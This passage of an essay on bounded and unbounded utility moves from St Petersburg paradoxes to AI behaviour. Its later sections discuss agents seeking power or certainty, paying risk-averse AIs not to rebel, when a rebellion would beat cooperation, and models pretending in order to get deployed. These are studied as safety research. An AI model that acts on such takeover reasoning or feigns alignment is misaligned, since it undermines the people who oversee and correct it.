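Background uncertainty also gives an argument against anyone who refuses long shots. Wilkinson's argument resembles Kosonen's case of the distant planet, but it uses uncertainty about how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which is independent of the gamble. In Kosonen's case, the planet's population depended on whether the gamble would succeed. However small its chance of success, a long shot stochastically dominates a sure good for some prize and some wide enough uncertainty. An agent that respects stochastic dominance must either be reckless or let its uncertainty about Egypt influence its choices.

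An earlier version of Wilkinson's argument used facts about the ancient Indus Valley instead of uncertainty. It would be absurd for an agent to prefer the long shot now while expecting to reject it whatever archaeologists discovered about the valley. Russell shows that a reckless agent can't rely on this reasoning, because it has Lin's problem. It prefers the Petrograd game to a separate St Petersburg game, but would want to switch after learning what the Petrograd game had paid, whatever the amount.

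The later version avoids this objection. Wilkinson notes that its premises also imply almost every verdict of expected value theory, so they leave almost no room for caution about risk. Someone who is confident that some caution is reasonable can therefore reject a premise.

### Russell's two games

Such arguments rest on separability, the broad principle that what an agent cannot affect is irrelevant to its choice. Russell proves that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when the total number of happy lives is all that matters. The proof compares two pairs of St Petersburg games.

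The full game pays 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of tosses, and the reduced game pays 2ⁿ − 1. The full game is better by stochastic dominance. By separability, playing the full game both on Earth and on a distant planet must be better than playing the reduced game in both places.

In the version from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, someone tosses a dime until it lands heads, and tosses a penny once. Both full games pay 2ⁿ lives, where n is the number of dime tosses. The reduced game on Earth pays 1 life if the penny lands heads, and otherwise pays one less than twice the full game's prize. The distant reduced game does the same with the penny's heads and tails swapped. Each reduced game then has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, as required.

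| Penny, dime tosses | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Each full game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reduced game on Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Distant reduced game | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two full games | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two reduced games | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

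The two reduced games always create exactly as many lives as the two full games, so neither pair can be better.

This result is a problem for defenders of unbounded utility who rely on separability, but it does not vindicate bounded functions of the total, which violate separability even in finite cases. Defenders could apply the principle only when the distant prospect has finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle still supports recklessness, but Russell sees no obvious reason to accept it that would not also support the general one. Wilkinson adds that ancient history would still be relevant under the restriction, because a rational agent perhaps can't rule out that Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

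Wilkinson's own repair is to apply separability only when the distant prospect is independent of the agent's options. The games in the table share a dime, so the restricted principle does not cover them. His simplest defence is that people should keep as much separability as stochastic dominance and transitivity allow. That argument is reasonable for someone who already finds separability compelling, but it will not persuade anyone whose confidence in the principle depended on its holding everywhere.

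An agent can avoid the problem more easily by admitting only integrable probabilities. Neither game is integrable, so Russell's proof does not apply. For the remaining prospects, the expected number of lives is the expected number nearby plus the expected number far away. The distant part is the same for every option, so it cancels out when the agent compares them.

The table compares the options on the assumption that more lives are always better, with no limit.

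| Option | Keeps | Gives up | Reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrable probabilities only | Expected utility, stochastic dominance and separability | Some infinite mixtures, and priors that favour every simply described large world | Yes, about any long shot it believes in |
| Tail discounting | A finite value for every prospect | Independence, and safety from money pumps with finite prizes | No |
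| Ord's infinite values | Half the value for half the chance of a game | Continuity, and a definite ranking of some games | Yes |
| Goodsell's symmetries | A complete ranking, independence and stochastic dominance | Continuity, separability and an explicit construction | Yes |
| One infinitely bad outcome | Independence, and strict priority for safety | Continuity, and any trade-off against the risk of disaster | Yes, about avoiding disaster |
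| Stochastic dominance alone | Freedom to refuse many long shots | A complete ranking, and choices unaffected by background uncertainty | Only when background uncertainty is wide enough |

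## What a bound changes in an AI agent's behaviour

A bound limits how much utility an agent can get, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop when it is close to that limit. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it completes its task and 0 otherwise, and its current plan would succeed with probability 0.999999. If building a second factory would raise this to 0.9999999, expected utility would rise by 0.0000009. An agent that maximises expected utility would build the factory unless doing so lowered its expected utility by more than that in some other way.

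### The drive for certainty

Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Even after making them, the AI can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its evidence might be faulty. It therefore has a reason to make more, to lower the tiny probability that it has fallen short. Changing the goal to exactly a million doesn't help, because the AI can then keep recounting the paperclips and acquire more computers to check its reasoning.

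AIXI's rewards are bounded too, but Wyeth and Hutter think it would arguably still seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards those creators chose. Controlling the source of its rewards would make high rewards more certain.

A designer can counter the agent's drive to become more certain by adding a penalty to its utility function. If exceeding a budget lowers the agent's utility by 0.001, that loss is more than a thousand times the utility the second factory adds. But the penalty has to cover every way of becoming more certain, including ways the designer hasn't thought of.

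The agent would not fight for the factory if fighting carried a 1% risk of losing everything, because its chance of success would fall from 0.999999 to at most 0.99. An agent near its bound therefore avoids risky conflicts but still takes whatever it can get safely. An agent with unbounded utility would accept the same risk if the prize were large enough.

### Low bounds and high bounds

How close an agent is to the bound depends on its utility curve. If the utility of n units of resources is n/(n + 1), 9 units are worth 0.9 and nothing is worth more than 1, so the agent prefers 9 units for certain to an 80% chance of everything. If the utility is n/(n + 1,000,000), 9 units are worth only about 0.000009. The agent would then give them up for an 80% chance of 12 units, or for a one-in-100,000 chance of everything, if "everything" is far more than a million units.

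With the slow curve, wealth the agent already has makes it more willing to gamble, just as past lives did. Suppose the agent with utility n/(n + 1) already has 1,000 units and would keep them whatever happened. It now prefers an 80% chance of everything (expected utility 0.9998) to a sure 9 units more (0.9990). The fast curve again avoids this.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

The fast curve is the basis of a proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought report by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They suggest training AIs to value resources with diminishing returns, so that people can pay an AI to cooperate if it turns out to have bad goals. Their main example uses the fast curve with a K of $100, which gives wealth of w dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w).

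Suppose that such an AI would succeed in a rebellion with probability s and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment of x dollars with probability p. The prize for rebelling is so large that its utility is practically 1, so the AI cooperates if

p(1 − e^(−x/K)) > s,

which means that x must exceed K × ln(p/(p − s)). If p is no greater than s, no payment is enough.

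| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed, K = $100 | Payment needed, K = $1 million | Share of the prize a risk-neutral AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 | $0.8 million | 56% |
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.9 million | 98% |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million | 99% |
| 99% | 99.9% | None is enough | None is enough | More than all of it |

The second row is Forethought's example. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.9 million to about $1,000 a day. Even the higher wage could still be cheap for the work of a superintelligent system.

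K can also be too low. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a K of $100 it cooperates, but with a K of $10 it steals, because $10 already has a utility of 0.63.

The last row of the table shows the drive for certainty again. An AI that is surer of winning than of being paid will rebel, however low its bound. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their bad goals or help with safety research. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic objected that the plan might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. This is a fair description of what the bound does, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use the time.

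A takeover might also attract a cautious AI because it would remove uncertainty. For example, an AI that wants paperclips could worry that human affairs will unpredictably change how many exist in the long run. Forethought calculates that this uncertainty raises the payment needed only slightly. If a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, provided that cooperation and failed rebellion expose the AI to the same kind of uncertainty.

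### Where the proposal could go wrong

Forethought's function has an upper bound but no lower one. This is harmless while it applies only to wealth that can't fall below zero. But suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and applies the function to the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. Then 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, and the AI would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million risk of that outcome. This makes the AI very vulnerable to threats. A threat of about 4,600 red paperclips would outweigh anything good it could gain, even if it thought the threat had only a 10⁻²⁰ probability of being carried out. A lower bound would limit the effect of threats, but would also make the AI seek risks when things are going badly.

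In a more alarming example from Forethought, an AI that cares only about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within constraints.

Critics in the discussion also doubted that such AIs would be useful, since running a company or solving a hard research problem involves risk. Forethought answers that the AI only needs to be cautious about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are cautious about their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. Rewarding an AI this way works when somebody can measure the results. For safety research, where bad work may look good, Forethought suggests paying the AI later, once people can judge the work. At the odds in the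 table's second row, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633 instead of $394.

Another commenter thought people might be better off with AIs that seek risks. Such an AI might attempt a takeover early and fail, and the failed attempt would be much more convincing evidence of danger than an AI's acceptance of a deal. The reply was that an AI would attempt this only if it had a real chance of winning, perhaps more than 1%. The same commenter worried that training for caution might produce paranoid AIs that never risk revealing themselves, even to accept a deal. Researchers have begun to study what training does in this respect.

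### Training the attitude

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. In Forethought's first experiments with language models, this caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a character instead of demonstrating choices. They wrote twelve short descriptions with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and specified the same curve with a K of $100. One copy of a model, the teacher, had the description in its prompt. Another copy was trained to give the teacher's answers without the description. The training questions described open-ended situations, and the researchers reserved choices between two gambles with stated probabilities for testing.

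In one test question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and otherwise losing everything
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and otherwise losing everything.

The second option has a far higher expected value. But with a K of $100, either gain leaves the agent practically at its bound, so the choice depends on the probabilities, 86% against 78%, and the first option is correct.

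The experiments trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma models came close to matching their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less on the standard menus. When the format changed, for example when the model had to act through a tool or divide a budget freely, the best Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the menus. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the menus did at least as well as the others.

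Character training also had side effects. One Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. General knowledge scores hardly changed. These results show that training can change which gambles a model picks in hypothetical cases, but a model that picks $40 over a coin toss for $100 may not be as cautious when it has a real chance to seize power.

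### Reward in training and utility in the agent

Training of this kind is meant to shape the agent's own utility function, but bounding the reward in training doesn't necessarily bound that function. Reward and utility are the same in AIXI, which by definition maximises its reward. In a trained network, reward is a score that an algorithm uses to adjust the parameters, and the resulting agent may pursue something else. Suppose each training episode gives a reward of 1 for making a hundred paperclips and 0 otherwise. An agent that values only the reward and an agent that values paperclips without limit could both score 1 every time. We can't infer from the limit on the reward what the second agent would sacrifice for a tiny chance of 10²⁰ paperclips.

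An AI can likewise be cautious about one kind of reward without being cautious about others. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose caution about reward can be adjusted, tested on tasks such as completing film reviews with positive sentiment. A cautious model avoids completions that might score badly, but the task doesn't test what it would do with money or computing power. Forethought also considered paying AIs in "points", which would cost nothing, but an AI could be cautious about points and still gamble everything for paperclips.

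Forethought proposes linking reward to real payments instead. After each reward, the trainer pays the AI just enough to raise the utility of its wealth by a fixed multiple of that reward. The increases add up, so if the AI starts with wealth A₀ and ends with A after a total reward of G,

u(A) = u(A₀) + βG,

where β is the fixed multiple. A policy with a higher expected reward then also has a higher expected utility of wealth. Ordinary training for reward thus favours the choices of an agent with the intended curve.

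For example, let K be $100 and β be 0.1, ignore discounting, and suppose the AI starts with nothing and earns rewards of 1 each. The AI is paid $10.54 for the first reward, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. The payments rise because each extra dollar adds less utility. A tenth reward would have to raise the AI's utility to its bound, which no finite payment can do, so the trainer must limit the total reward or choose a smaller β.

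The method teaches nothing about risk if the total reward can take only two values, because every agent then prefers a higher chance of the larger payment. It also guarantees only that training rewards the right choices. An agent that makes those choices may have learned a different function that agrees with the intended one at low stakes, or may be pretending to get deployed. Forethought acknowledges both problems but argues that a simple curve may be easier to instil than a full set of good values.

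### Whether AI systems have utility functions

All of this assumes that a capable AI will act as though it maximises expected utility. A well-known argument for this assumption is that anyone could exploit an AI that didn't by offering it a series of trades that guarantee it a loss, and that developers will train such weaknesses out. Bales (2023) rejects each step of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*

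First, he finds no argument of this kind for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, but this isn't a guaranteed loss. Continuity is also the axiom that made unbounded utility contradictory once prospects could have infinitely many outcomes. So an AI can avoid every guaranteed loss in a finite series of trades without having a bounded utility function.

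Second, developers may not remove every weakness. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet companies survive. A weakness matters only if somebody can exploit it, and removing it takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities.

Third, even if an AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict its behaviour without knowing its utility function. Any behaviour maximises a function that gives utility 1 to the actions the agent takes and 0 to all others, and this function is bounded. Some bounded function therefore trivially describes any AI, so the useful question is whether a simple function of things like money or lives does. Bales concludes that training may push AIs towards approximately maximising expected utility, and that what they value may matter more than whether they fit the theory exactly.

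Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for such values in language models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting utilities to the choices. The fit was better for more capable models. For quantities such as numbers of lives, they fitted logarithmic curves, which have no upper limit. But a good fit over a limited range can't show whether utility would eventually level off. A model that must pick one of two outcomes also produces data to fit even if it has no consistent preferences, so one has to check whether its answers stay the same when the question is asked differently.

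Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) made such checks in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* by finding the sure amount that a model treats as equal in value to a gamble. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a result the researchers count as exactly risk-neutral. GPT-5.6's answers barely changed with the wording, but Claude Opus 5's answer moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

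Their experiment with dollars comes closer to testing for a bound. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average value. The table shows how far below that average a sure amount could be and still be worth as much to the agent as the gamble. The last three rows give the theoretical figures for agents that start with nothing.

| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
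|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Logarithm | 13% | 13% |
| Slow curve, K = $100 | 2% | 25% |
| Fast curve, K = $100 | 1% | 50% |

For an agent whose discount is the same at all stakes, the logarithm is the dividing line between bounded and unbounded utility, because it adds the same utility for every doubling of wealth. If the agent's discount is larger than the logarithm's 13.4%, each doubling adds less than the one before, by a constant factor, and the total stays below a limit. If the discount is smaller, utility grows without limit. At $10 million, three of the models have discounts above 13.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol has one below it. This is weak evidence that some models' valuations of money level off, since nobody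 knows whether their discounts would stay that high at larger stakes.

A single curve would not describe these models. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself but at 7.76 for a person. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports more stable attitudes in some models, using tasks such as drone navigation and medical triage. But a stable level of caution need not come from a utility function. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate caution about risk from the declining usefulness of money, or to establish that the models have coherent utilities. They also tested only 50-50 gambles, whereas a bound matters most when an enormous prize has a tiny probability.
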